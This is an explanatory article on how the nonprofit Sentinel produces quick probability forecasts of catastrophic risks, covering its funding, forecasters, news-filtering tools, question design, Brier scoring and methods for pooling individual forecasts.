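# How Sentinel makes quick forecasts of catastrophic risks

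## What Sentinel is and who makes its forecasts

Sentinel is a small nonprofit that watches the news for early signs of global catastrophic risks, which are possible events, such as a major war or a pandemic, that would do serious harm worldwide. Its foresight team, a handful of experienced forecasters, discusses the most worrying items and estimates the probability of what might follow. The team publishes the results in a newsletter, the Global Risks Weekly Roundup ("the weekly brief"), and works faster when a crisis breaks, as it did when Israel struck Iran in June 2025.

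In the 20 April 2026 issue of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch*, for example, Sempere (2026) reported a 14% chance that a cyberattack or a campaign of cyberattacks would cause more than $15 billion in damage within a year. That number combines several people's separate estimates, which ranged from 5% to 25%.

### From a $10,000 trial to a standing team

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and programmer, started Sentinel with $10,000 that he raised in March 2024 through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The money paid for a proof of concept with a first group of forecasters and about five volunteers on standby. Rai Sur, a software engineer who had cofounded a cryptocurrency company, joined him as cofounder. In July 2024 a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $85,000. By that autumn, according to *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Munn, rai and NunoSempere, 2024), Sentinel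 had four forecasters, an emergency response team of ten and a weekly report. Sempere and Sur wrote the memo, which Saul Munn posted for them, and asked for between $346,000 and $852,000 a year.

A year later, the founders wrote in *Sentinel* (rai and NunoSempere, 2025) that their budget was about $300,000 a year, of which only about $85,000 went on forecasting. That money paid five people to work part-time, at less than the market rate, which they accepted because they believed in the project. By then Sentinel had registered as a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity under US law, and its newsletter had grown from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in twelve months. The founders had raised $700,000 towards a planned budget of about $1.6 million.

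Sentinel is not a secure institution. In *Forecasting global disasters*, a grant application, Sempere (2025) wrote that if donor funding fell through, he would try to live off subscriptions or sell services to hedge funds, and otherwise shut Sentinel down or shrink it drastically. The application won $50,000. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), which announced the grant, discloses that Sempere also evaluates applications for the same programme, and that an outside funder shared the cost for that reason.

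The latest known list of forecasters, on Sentinel's page about itself, consists of Sempere, Vidur Kapur, Tolga Bilge, Leif Sigrúnsson and someone listed only as Lisa. On the same page, Sentinel asks for money, for help spreading its work, and for more staff, including forecasters and possibly someone to lead emergency response.

### The case for speed

The founders start from the claim that some dangers are impossible to foresee years ahead. In *fund sentinel for q4 2024*, Nuño (2024) wrote that he worried most about "risks and interactions that are hard to conceptualize long beforehand". He called this the biggest philosophical difference between Sentinel and other projects in effective altruism, the movement that provides much of the funding for work on catastrophic risk. He argued that those projects tend to pick a threat model first and work down from it. The memo adds that a plan based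 on a theory of the coming decades can run for a long time before anything shows the theory to be wrong, and by then much of the work may be wasted. According to the memo, people who follow events week by week discover their mistakes sooner.

They also hold that good forecasters do best over short spans. Munn and colleagues write that some people have a remarkable talent for forecasting events months away. The best-known evidence for this comes from a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that five teams and a control group gave probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events between a month and a year away. One question asked whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013.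 The winning team was the Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers.

The word "superforecaster" comes from that project. It means a person with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, and it is also a title that the company Good Judgment, the project's commercial successor, gives to its top forecasters. The tournament's organisers chose questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. In most months, the probability of most catastrophes is far below 10%, so the tournament provides little evidence of how accurately superforecasters can estimate the risks that Sentinel tracks.

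Linch Zhang had already made a longer version of the case in *Early-warning Forecasting Center*, an essay the memo refers readers to. Zhang observed that most work on forecasting covers spans of about a week to three years, while most arguments for its value appeal to spans of more than ten years. Zhang argued that better short-range forecasts could lower the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse even without any progress on long-range forecasting.

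The founders also argue that if a disaster is large enough, starting the response days or even hours sooner saves many lives on average, even though most warnings will come to nothing. By November 2025 they had added AI to the argument. They expect dangers to come more often and develop faster as AI spreads, so people will have to notice, judge and act on them more quickly.

Forecasters can assign a probability only to an event that somebody has thought to ask about, but the dangers that worry Sempere most are those nobody has yet described. Sentinel addresses this by constantly scanning the news, which can reveal a threat nobody imagined in 2024 if its first signs appear some weeks before it does its damage. This approach seems right for a new virus or a military build-up, but less convincing for a disaster that gives no early signs.

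### From forecast to action

Sentinel's original design paired the forecasters with people who would act on their warnings. According to Sentinel's main website, when the foresight team judges that a catastrophe may be coming, it alerts the emergency response team, then the public, and then works with the responders on possible scenarios and their probabilities.

The responders are volunteers with mixed skills who are inactive most of the time. Where a capable organisation already exists, their job is to get it to act earlier by finding the right people inside it and writing messages to persuade them. Where none exists, they should do as much of the work as they can until someone better placed takes over. The memo's examples include building websites, gathering data and carrying out other groups' emergency plans.

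Sentinel is modeled on VaccinateCA, a volunteer group, mostly from the technology industry, that formed during the COVID-19 vaccine rollout in California. Nobody had the job of telling people where to find spare doses, and providers were throwing some away at the end of the day. The volunteers called pharmacies, collected county health departments' social media posts and put the results online. Within days, Munn and colleagues write, they had a fuller and more accurate picture than the official channels. They later covered the whole country and worked with Google, and the founders credit them with saving thousands of lives.

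VaccinateCA is a good example of private people acting faster than a government, but a weaker example of what Sentinel set out to do, because it needed no forecast. Everyone knew there was a pandemic, but the response lacked organisation. Volunteers face a harder decision when a small team says that something terrible has become likely and most people disagree, because they must then choose whether to spend money and risk their reputations on it. In their memo, the founders call the response arm "unproven" and report that early sceptics told them to stick to forecasting. When a reader of the 2024 appeal asked to see the team's operating procedures, Sur replied that there were none yet, only the forecasters' minutes and a Slack workspace for raising the alarm.

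Sempere wrote in 2025 that Sentinel had moved towards foresight and automated tools essentially because funders preferred them. In November of that year, rai and NunoSempere confirmed that they had de-emphasised emergency response for lack of money, though they still thought that a big part of Sentinel's impact depended on it. They listed what they had no funding for: $130,000 for an alert system, $150,000 a year for someone to run the team, $100,000 in cash for use within a day and $45,000 for three drills. Sentinel now describes the emergency response team as "somewhat inactive" and lists nine members, including the two founders.

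For now, Sentinel mostly delivers published probabilities, which can only have an effect through the people who read them. The founders say the readers include AI company staff, diplomats and US government employees, but this doesn't show whether the forecasts affect their decisions. JS Denain, a donor, commented on the 2024 appeal that the weekly reports had taught Denain interesting things but had not yet changed any decisions. Denain did expect the reports to give earlier warning if bird flu became serious.

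### How to read and score a forecast

A forecast is evidence about the forecaster only if someone can later say whether it came true. When the event happens or the deadline arrives, someone decides whether the answer to the question is yes or no. Forecasters call this decision the resolution. It is easy for a missile launch but may be hard for the cyberattack question, because someone must first choose whose estimate of the damage to trust.

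Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in the past. On the cyberattack question, Sentinel's team pointed to three email worms of the early 2000s, Klez, Sobig and Mydoom, as attacks that had exceeded the $15 billion threshold. If those were the only three in about 25 years, the base rate is 3 ÷ 25, or 12% a year, slightly below the team's forecast of 14%. Forecasters then adjust the base rate up or down for whatever is new. In this case that included Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos, which the company had judged too dangerous to release.

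The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does. A person who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes there is a 20% chance, and says so, expects to score 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Forecasting 10% instead would raise the expected score to 0.17, which is worse, and any other departure from 20% would also worsen it.

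Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match outcomes. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. A person can be well calibrated while knowing very little, by giving the base rate every time. The Brier score also improves when a forecaster gives probabilities above the base rate to events that happen and below it to events that don't.

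Both measures work less well for rare events. Suppose that one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 5%, and it does not happen. Their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.0025, a tiny difference even though one estimate is five times the other. It takes a great many such questions, or one disaster, to tell the two forecasters apart. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, and the founders, who give Sentinel's Brier score as 0.1777, admit that they are unsure what to compare it with.

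### The forecasters and their record

Sempere leads the foresight team. Kapur has degrees in medicine and public health and forecasts for Good Judgment, the Swift Centre (another professional forecasting group), the research institute RAND and a hedge fund. Bilge, a mathematician by training, works on AI policy at the nonprofit ControlAI and has forecast for the Swift Centre. Lisa focuses on biological and geopolitical risks and works with the Swift Centre and RAND's forecasting programme. Kapur, Bilge and Lisa are all superforecasters and members of Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Sempere cofounded.

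The founders say about half the team leans left and half leans right, so the briefs tend to give both partisan views of a contentious topic. They think this earns them trust among right-leaning readers and gives their warnings more legitimacy. The team's professional backgrounds are much less varied than its politics. If Sentinel and the Swift Centre agree about a danger, that may be partly because the same people work for both.

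Three of the five have public scores on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting website that anyone can join. The site adds the squared gaps for "yes" and "no" together, so its scores are double those in the example above and are best compared with the median forecaster's. In the profiles that accompany Samotsvety's *Team achievements*, last updated in 2023, Bilge has 0.164 against a median of 0.254, Sempere 0.206 against 0.29, and Kapur 0.276 against 0.372. Their errors were 26% to 35% smaller than the median. This is solid evidence that each is skilled at forecasting ordinary questions.

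Sentinel's publicity puts more emphasis on Samotsvety's wins in the CSET-Foretell forecasting tournament in 2020 and 2021. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, set up the tournament for questions about technology and security, and it was later renamed INFER. Scores were relative to other forecasters, and lower scores were better. In 2020 Samotsvety scored −0.912 and the runner-up −0.062. In 2021 Samotsvety scored −3.259, compared with −0.889 for the runner-up and −0.267 for the tournament's own professional forecasters.

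Two wins in a row by such margins are unlikely to be luck. But Samotsvety lists the winning team as Sempere, Misha Yagudin and Eli Lifland, and only Sempere forecasts for Sentinel. Skill at the tournament's technology and security policy questions probably helps with wars, outbreaks and cyberattacks, but the tournament did not test anyone on judging a catastrophe while the news was still coming in. Sempere and Sur nonetheless quote at length the blogger Scott Alexander's praise for the win in their memo's section on the foresight team. The memo's one example of a success by Sentinel itself is its forecast on a single yes-or-no question, that the World Health Organization would declare mpox an international emergency in 2024.

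Sempere has been more modest in conversation. When Munn wrote under the memo that Samotsvety was "far and away" the best forecasting team in the world, Sempere replied that this was kind but seemed overstated. He wrote that the Swift Centre, Good Judgment and the professional forecasters at Metaculus, a large prediction platform, were "pretty good as well", and claimed that Samotsvety's advantage over them was focus.

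## The weekly brief: from millions of news items to a few probabilities

Sentinel publishes the weekly brief on Mondays, as a newsletter and as a narrated recording of about 15 minutes. It published every Monday from 27 October 2025 to 26 January 2026, including over Christmas and New Year. Each issue opens with a summary of the main news and forecasts, then covers the week by region and subject. Sentinel says the process starts with millions of news items a week. It ends with perhaps five to ten probabilities.

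### Collecting and sorting the news

A program that Sempere named after the watching eye in *The Lord of the Rings* does much of the collecting. In *Eye of Sauron*, the program's public description, Sempere says it searches for "existentially important news", which he defines as events that could kill more than a million people, and precursors of such events. Its main sources are Google News, a Chinese military news site, Wikipedia's current events page and GDELT, a public database of worldwide news coverage. It also collects from CNN, the technology forum Hacker News, announcements of weapons sales and the White House's list of presidential actions.

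Sempere uses language models to filter out most of the irrelevant items, then groups the rest into clusters so that, for example, many reports of one missile test appear together. A person goes through the clusters on a plain text screen. They open items to read their summaries, dismiss duplicates in bulk, and save whatever looks worth discussing to a file.

Social media needs separate tools. *Sentinel's twitter tooling* (Sempere, 2025) describes software that collects posts from chosen Twitter accounts and lets users ask questions about them. Reddit is harder because of its size. rai and NunoSempere wanted to follow about 100,000 of its forums and estimated that a shallow reading would cost about 50 cents per forum. One pass would cost about $50,000, while Sentinel was spending around $500 a month to run AI models. They found that a cheap model could do the first pass and still pick up useful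 signals, leaving the expensive models to read whatever it flagged.

Sentinel has not published how many items pass each stage, or how often the models discard something important. The second figure would be more useful, because forecasters can't assess a story they never see. The forecasters also read Twitter themselves, which gives some protection against missed stories. But the founders want them to do less of this and spend the time deciding what the software should watch, which would make the method depend more on the filter.

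### From a saved item to a published forecast

The forecasters discuss the news items that get through and estimate probabilities for some of them. This takes some work, because they first have to turn a general worry into a question that someone can later answer yes or no. When a ceasefire began in Gaza in October 2025, the team wanted to know whether it would hold. "Hold" is vague, so in Sentinel's *Gaza ceasefire agreed, Trump threatens 100% tariffs on China, OpenAI subpoena controversy* (2025), they estimated the chance that Israeli military activity would kill fewer than 150 people in the Gaza Strip over the next six months. Their aggregate estimate was 55%, with a range of 40% to 70%.

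Other questions need a rule for cases between a clear yes and a clear no. Sentinel's *Trump walks back Greenland threats, US sends warships to the Middle East* (2026), the issue of 26 January, gave a 17% chance (10% to 24%) of regime change in Iran before April. Regime change would count only if the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the force that protects the regime, lost power, so the answer would be no if the clerics fell but the Guards stayed in control.

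The same issue includes one forecaster's reasoning on that question. The forecaster counted about three regime changes since the end of the First World War and put the base rate at 3–4% a year, or about 0.6% for the nine weeks in question. The protests had died down, so the forecaster thought the outcome depended on what the US or Israel did, and even a strike that removed the supreme leader might end in a deal with the rest of the regime. But American forces were gathering and the economy was collapsing, and the team's lowest estimate was about 16 times the base rate. The answer turned out to be no, and the Guards were still active in April, when Sempere reported that their boats were firing on ships in the Strait of Hormuz.

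Sentinel has documented its software much better than its forecasting. It has not published who chooses the questions, who words them, or what criteria an item must meet to get a probability. Readers cannot tell how many people answered a given question or who later decides how it resolved. Sentinel also has not said whether forecasters write down their numbers before hearing anyone else's. If they move towards a colleague's estimate before committing to their own, the printed range will understate how much they disagreed. Sempere says he is holding back on the software because it is part of Sentinel's edge, and he has released it for non-commercial use only. That reason does not seem to apply to the forecasting procedure.

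The weekly pace also leads to some slips. The issue of 20 April 2026 gives the upper end of its range for a cyberattack that crashes the stock market as 3.5% in one place and 3% in another. It also gives $78 billion as the 95th percentile of damage from a cyberattack, "with a median of $100B". A median cannot exceed the 95th percentile of the same distribution, so the $100 billion is presumably the median of the forecasters' individual 95th percentiles, but readers have to infer this.

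Each issue carries a coloured circle in its title. In the summer of 2025 Sentinel explained that green means the team sees no signals of global catastrophic risks arriving in the short term. It has not published a definition of yellow or a rule for changing colour. The five issues from 13 April to 11 May 2026, during the American blockade of Iranian ports, were yellow, and the next three were green. Green issues can still include forecasts of serious events. In the green issue of 25 May, Sentinel's team gave a 90% interval of 3,500 to 200,000 suspected Ebola deaths by the end of the year, and the green issue of 26 January included a 66% chance of an American strike on Iran.

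### Two forecasts with similar numbers

During Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He said they would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models.

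Four days later, in the issue of 18 May, Sentinel asked whether the US and China would publicly announce a bilateral AI arrangement before 2027. For an arrangement to count, both governments would have to "state or clearly imply reciprocal expectations, commitments, rules, or norms" for the development, deployment, security or military use of AI. The forecasters gave this a 21% chance, with a range of 15% to 35%. They gave an 8.7% chance (5% to 15%) that, by the same deadline, the US would publicly support an international AI body that included China and had a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

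Under the question's wording, the arrangement need not be a treaty. An implied norm is enough, and it need only cover one of the four subjects. But the announcement must be public and the expectations mutual, so Bessent's statement was not enough. The protocol might qualify if both governments announced it and each accepted some obligation under it. The forecasters gave a probability of 21%, presumably because they expected the protocol to arrive too late or not to meet those conditions.

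The talks moved slowly over the summer. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) still called the dialogue "proposed" in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They advised both governments to limit it to a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation. If the governments take that advice, they could hold useful talks, but the answer to Sentinel's question could still be no. In August, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* said the two countries were moving further apart. The question stays open until 31 December 2026, but the news up to August suggested the answer would be no.

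Four months before the China question, the same team gave a 30% chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act before March 2026. The law lets a president use troops against unrest inside the United States. Federal immigration agents had just shot and killed a protester, Alex Pretti, in Minneapolis. Trump had called on every Democratic governor and mayor to "formally cooperate" with his administration, and the forecasters thought he might later treat a refusal as insurrection. About 1,500 airborne troops and several hundred military police had orders to prepare to deploy.

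The two aggregates, 21% on the China question and 30% on the Insurrection Act, are not far apart, but the forecasters disagreed much more about the Act. Their estimates ranged from 5% to 65%. In odds, the highest was about 35 times the lowest, compared with about three times on the China question. According to Sentinel, the forecasters agreed that the administration was working towards invoking the Act but disagreed about how soon. That explanation is more useful than the 30%, because readers can use it to watch for signs of timing, such as the orders to the troops.

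The deadline appears to have passed without Trump invoking the Act. The International Bar Association's *Editorial* (2026) for February and March still described invoking it as something he had threatened to do. If he didn't invoke it, the aggregate forecast earned a Brier score of 0.09, while the forecaster who gave the lowest probability scored 0.0025 and the one who gave the highest scored 0.42. The crowd on Good Judgment Open's *Will the US president invoke the Insurrection Act before 20 May 2026?* (2026) also took the threat seriously. Its forecast stood at 33.7% at one point, after falling almost 14 percentage points in a week, though that question allowed eleven more weeks for Trump to invoke the Act.

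### What gets a number, and how far ahead

In October 2025, Sentinel reported in one sentence of the brief that White House officials were having increasingly serious conversations about using the Insurrection Act, but it gave no forecast. It added a probability in January, when there had been a killing, the president had issued an ultimatum and troops were on standby. The team does not consistently wait until a threat is concrete enough to have a deadline before forecasting it, though such a rule would make sense.

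The January issue has several dozen news items and five forecasts. Four are about war, a ceasefire, regime change and the Insurrection Act. The fifth is a 34% chance that Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety legislation, would win a Democratic primary for Congress. The items without a forecast include Xi's purge of China's most senior generals, a new framework for AI-assisted malware, and a report that a federal laboratory in Montana might have lost a dangerous biological agent. The laboratory report is much closer than a primary election to the million-death definition that guides the news filter, but it may have been too hard to word a question about it that anyone could resolve.

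In October the team gave no probabilities for the AI stories or for Ethiopia's accusation that Eritrea was preparing for war. It did give a 3% chance (1% to 8%) that Russia was behind an explosion at an ammunition factory in Tennessee or a fire at a Californian refinery. That kind of question may never resolve, since the truth about sabotage can stay secret. The team paired it with one that would, giving a 7.2% chance of a third fire or explosion at an American energy or defence facility before the end of the month. Some members said they would take a third incident as strong evidence of Russian involvement.

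Most deadlines fall between one month and one year away. In the issues from 13 April to 1 June 2026, questions about blockades and peace talks ran to the start of June, those about Ebola and AI regulation to the end of the year, and those about cyberattacks and company valuations to the following spring. The questions with the latest deadlines in those issues were about the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement among US states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national vote. These ran to the 2028 presidential election and, for the risk of a civil war, to 2030. Sentinel also sets shorter deadlines, as in February 2026, when it asked about a strike on Iran within two weeks.

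### Forecasting the same question again

Sentinel has no visible schedule for revisiting old questions. When a story is still developing, the team may update its forecast every week, as it did for the chance of an American strike on Iran by the end of March 2026.

| Issue | Aggregate | Range | News that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | 59% | 55% to 65% | Trump considers intervening to help protesters |
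| 19 January | 34% | 20% to 70% | Iran halts planned executions after US threats |
| 26 January | 66% | 50% to 78% | US sends fighter jets and an aircraft carrier |
| 23 February | 66% | 55% to 75% | US continues to build up its forces |

The strikes happened, and by 13 April the two countries were observing a fragile ceasefire. In hindsight, the 19 January forecast looks worst, because the team cut its estimate almost in half in response to good news and reversed the cut a week later. The forecasters were within ten points of each other on 12 January but fifty points apart seven days later. A narrow range can therefore simply mean that everyone is reading that week's news in the same way.

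By February the team was giving the probability of a strike by three deadlines: 38% by 8 March, 66% by the end of March and 79% by the end of June. These figures imply a 38% chance of a strike in the first two weeks, 28% in the rest of March and 13% in the following three months, with a 21% chance of no strike by the end of June. A single deadline would have hidden how imminent they thought a strike was.

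Sentinel takes much longer to update its forecasts on slower stories. In February 2025, the team estimated a 10% chance that Ukraine would join the EU before 2030, and it did not publish a new estimate, 32%, until December. Sentinel also gave a 25% chance that by January 2029 the US would acquire Greenland or enter a compact of free association with it, and raised that to 36.5% over nine months. Three weeks later, Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force, but Sentinel gave no new estimate in the issue that reported this.

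Returning to old questions also exposes misses. In the summer of 2025, Sentinel reminded readers that a month earlier it had given a 44% chance of a ceasefire in Gaza within 30 days. None had come, and Sentinel now gave a 17% chance for the next 30 days. Some forecasts are harder to score. On 1 December 2025, the team gave a 55% chance that the US military would attack Venezuelan territory before the end of the year. On 29 December, they reported that the US had "likely covertly struck" a facility there, and a week later that American forces had attacked openly and captured President Nicolás Maduro. The open attack came after the deadline, so the forecast came true only if the probable covert strike counts.

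### Why most questions are about precursors

Very few of these questions are about catastrophes as Sentinel defines them. The closest include a new conflict in Africa that kills more than 100,000 people within a year (17%, range 15% to 30%) and a US civil war by 2030 (about 2%). Sentinel's *NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown* (2025) also reported that the probability of Russia using a nuclear weapon within a year was rising slightly.

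A forecast that an event will kill a million people in the next few months would nearly always be a fraction of a percent, too low for forecasters to learn much from its score. Questions about a blockade or a troop deployment resolve within weeks, so forecasters can find out that they have misread a situation while it is still developing. The probabilities for these questions also tend to fall between 10% and 90%, where the evidence for forecasting skill is strongest.

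The drawback is that readers who learn that a strike on Iran is 66% likely must still work out for themselves how much this adds to the risk of a global catastrophe. The team sometimes helps by asking a conditional question. In December 2025 it gave an 8.6% chance that a drone attack would kill more than ten people in an advanced economy during 2026, and a 16% chance that, if so, an attack would kill more than 100, which implies a chance of about 1.4% for the larger attack. The forecasters also put the risk of a US civil war by 2030 at 2% if the voting compact took effect and 1.6% if it did not, although one forecaster's estimates were 7% and 2.5%. The team doesn't ask conditional questions about most precursors, and some questions, such as whether Anthropic's valuation will exceed OpenAI's by half, are hard to connect to any catastrophe.

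### What the Brier score can show

In November 2025, rai and NunoSempere published a calibration chart for Sentinel's forecasts and a Brier score of 0.1777. They did not say how many resolved questions the chart or the score was based on, and Sentinel does not appear to have published a newer score.

A score of 0.1777 is better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always answering 50%, but how much better depends on the questions. Suppose a forecaster answers 23% to every question in a set where 23% turn out yes. For those 23%, the squared gap is 0.77², or 0.593. For the other 77%, it is 0.23², or 0.053. The average is 0.23 × 0.593 + 0.77 × 0.053, or about 0.177, almost the same as Sentinel's score. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated but knows only the base rate and cannot tell one question from another. If only 5% of the questions turned out yes, always answering 5% would score 0.0475.

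A calibrated forecaster who gives a probability *p* expects to score *p*(1 − *p*). The five forecasts in the issue of 26 January 2026 were 66%, 17%, 5.1%, 30% and 34%, so their expected average score would be 0.170 if all five were perfectly calibrated. Sentinel's actual score is therefore about what a well-calibrated team would get on questions like these. This is mildly reassuring, since serious overconfidence would have pushed the score higher. But one issue is a small sample of Sentinel's questions, and a badly calibrated team could get the same score on easier ones.

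The missing question count also matters. With 100 questions at 23%, luck alone would typically move the average by about 0.02 in either direction, and with 400, by about 0.01. If the score includes repeated forecasts of one event, such as the strike on Iran, the effective number of questions is smaller than the count, because a single outcome determines all of those forecasts.

The founders doubted any comparison because "we don't select for question difficulty". They suggested Metaculus's score on AI questions, or the scores of individual Samotsvety forecasters, as possible benchmarks, but neither would solve the problem because those forecasters answered different questions. A fair comparison needs other people's forecasts on the same questions, made on the same day.

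## The October 2024 estimates: how individual forecasts are combined

The weekly brief gives an aggregate and a range but not the individual forecasts. In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety published estimates that included most of the individual forecasts, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. Three of the seven, Sempere, Kapur and Bilge, also write Sentinel's brief.

The group estimated the chance that each of 16 kinds of catastrophe would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. One forecaster pointed out that the war in Ukraine, with about 200,000 deaths in two years, had not reached this threshold.

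War came first at 23%, followed by a natural pandemic at 22% and "the unexpected" at 21%. "The unexpected" covers whatever the forecasters had not listed, and one of them found it funny that it ranked so high after they had tried to list everything that could go wrong. A third world war got 12% and AI 10%. Everything else got 2.5% or less, including an alien invasion at 0.00014%.

The figures add up to about 98%, but that is not the overall chance of a catastrophe, because one event can count under several categories. If an army used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. Leaving out world war, which the war category already includes, and treating the other categories as independent gives a 61% chance of at least one catastrophe. Because the categories overlap, the chance implied by the forecasters' estimates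 is lower, but they gave no combined figure.

Not everyone answered every question. Six people gave numbers for AI and for pandemics, but only three did for biological weapons and for climate change. Sempere wrote that the forecasters became "more laconic" towards the end.

### Six forecasts about AI

For most of the 16 categories, the group combined its forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. For *n* forecasts with odds *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the formula is:

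pooled odds = (*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

pooled probability = pooled odds ÷ (1 + pooled odds)

Averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting back gives the same answer, so many papers call the method log-odds averaging.

The six forecasts for AI were 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. As odds, they are 0.1111, 0.0101, 0.6667, 0.1905, 0.0204 and 0.5385. Their product is about 0.00000157, and the sixth root of that is 0.1078. Dividing 0.1078 by 1.1078 gives 9.7%, which appears as 10% in the summary table.

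*Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from AI models, lists three other simple rules: the ordinary average, the median and the harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal). They produce very different results from the same six people's forecasts.

| Rule | All six forecasts | Without the 1% forecast | With the 1% changed to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 17.3% | 20.6% | 17.2% |
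| Median | 13% | 16% | 13% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.7% | 14.8% | 6.8% |
| Harmonic mean | 3.5% | 7.0% | 0.6% |

Removing one sceptic raises the group's estimate by half, to about 15%. Removing the forecaster at 40% instead would lower it to 7%.

Some figures in the published summary table do not match the detailed entries. The table gives 23% for war and 12% for a third world war, but the entries give 25% and 15%. The mismatch is smaller for accidents with biological or chemical agents, at 2.4% and 2.6%. Most likely, each of these entries omits one person's forecast. The table's range for war starts at 18% and the entry's at 20%, and adding an 18% forecast to the five in the entry lowers the aggregate to 23%. Similarly, adding a 5% forecast, the bottom of the table's range for world war, to that entry produces 12%.

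### Whether to average odds or probabilities

The ordinary average is a poor guide when forecasts differ by factors of thousands, because the highest one determines the result. The three forecasts of an alien invasion were 0.1%, 0.0001% and 0.00000025%. Their ordinary average is 0.033%, about 250 times the published figure, and it would hardly change if the two lower forecasts were zero. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay against the geometric method, gave a more practical example in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at 1 in 10. The average is 1 in 100, which makes the tickets look like a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million.

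The method also handles new evidence consistently. Suppose some news leads every forecaster to double their odds of an AI catastrophe. Combining the six forecasts and then doubling the odds gives 17.7%, and so does doubling each person's odds first. With the ordinary average, combining first gives 29.5%, while doubling first gives 26.8%. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) calls this consistency "externally Bayesian", but also notes that the method is sensitive to probabilities near zero. A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the aggregate 0%, whatever the other forecasts are.

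The experimental evidence mostly favours working in odds, but the best results come from methods that do more than average the forecasts. Turner and colleagues (2014), in *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, first corrected each person's forecasts for bias and then averaged the log-odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging, though part of that gain presumably came from the correction, which Samotsvety did not make. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived a formula with one adjustable parameter and applied it to forecasts from more than 1,300 experts. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), their study found that extremizing, which means multiplying the average log-odds by a factor above 1, improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

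Extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50%, so it makes small probabilities smaller. A factor of 1.5 would lower the group's 9.7% estimate for AI to 3.4%. Extremizing makes sense if forecasters stay too close to 50%, but there is little reason to think they do this when estimating the chance of a million deaths. Samotsvety did not extremize its published figures.

For AI forecasters, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that averaging log-odds did not consistently beat averaging probabilities. It also argues formally for the ordinary average, which can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average because the Brier score squares the error, whereas the geometric mean of odds can. If AI did kill a million people in one year of the decade, the six individual forecasts would have an average Brier score of 0.706. Their ordinary average would score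 0.683, and the geometric mean of odds would do worse, at 0.815. If it did not, the geometric mean would score best, at 0.009. The geometric mean's advantage on rare disasters therefore comes from the many cases in which nothing happens, and its disadvantage is largest when a disaster does happen, which is the case Sentinel is meant to detect.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* also objects that the combined probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose that exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. One commenter suggested scaling the results up so that they total 100%. The author replied that the probability of the first event would then depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

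Much of this dispute is about where the forecasts come from. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, imagine two people who start with the same beliefs about a coin and toss it separately. One sees 70 heads in 100 tosses and the other sees 30. Each ends up with a probability distribution over the coin's chance of landing heads. An ordinary average of the two distributions has peaks near 30% and 70%, although half of the 200 tosses were heads. The geometric method gives a single peak at 50%, but with only as much confidence as 100 tosses would justify.

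For single probabilities, which Samotsvety was combining, the same example favors the ordinary average, even though the result above seems to favor the geometric method. Pettigrew and Weisberg show that when both people have seen large samples of equal size, the ordinary average of their forecasts for the next toss comes close to the right answer. Suppose that two forecasters each study 100 different historical crises, and that 10 of the first set and 1 of the second led to war. They forecast 10% and 1%. The combined record is 11 in 200, or 5.5%, which equals the ordinary average of their forecasts. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%.

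The geometric method is easier to justify when forecasters are all following the same situation. Another commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who had all watched one situation develop but had last checked it at different times. The more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts with later information, so averaging log-odds did better than averaging probabilities. Sentinel's forecasters seem to be in a similar position during a fast-moving crisis.

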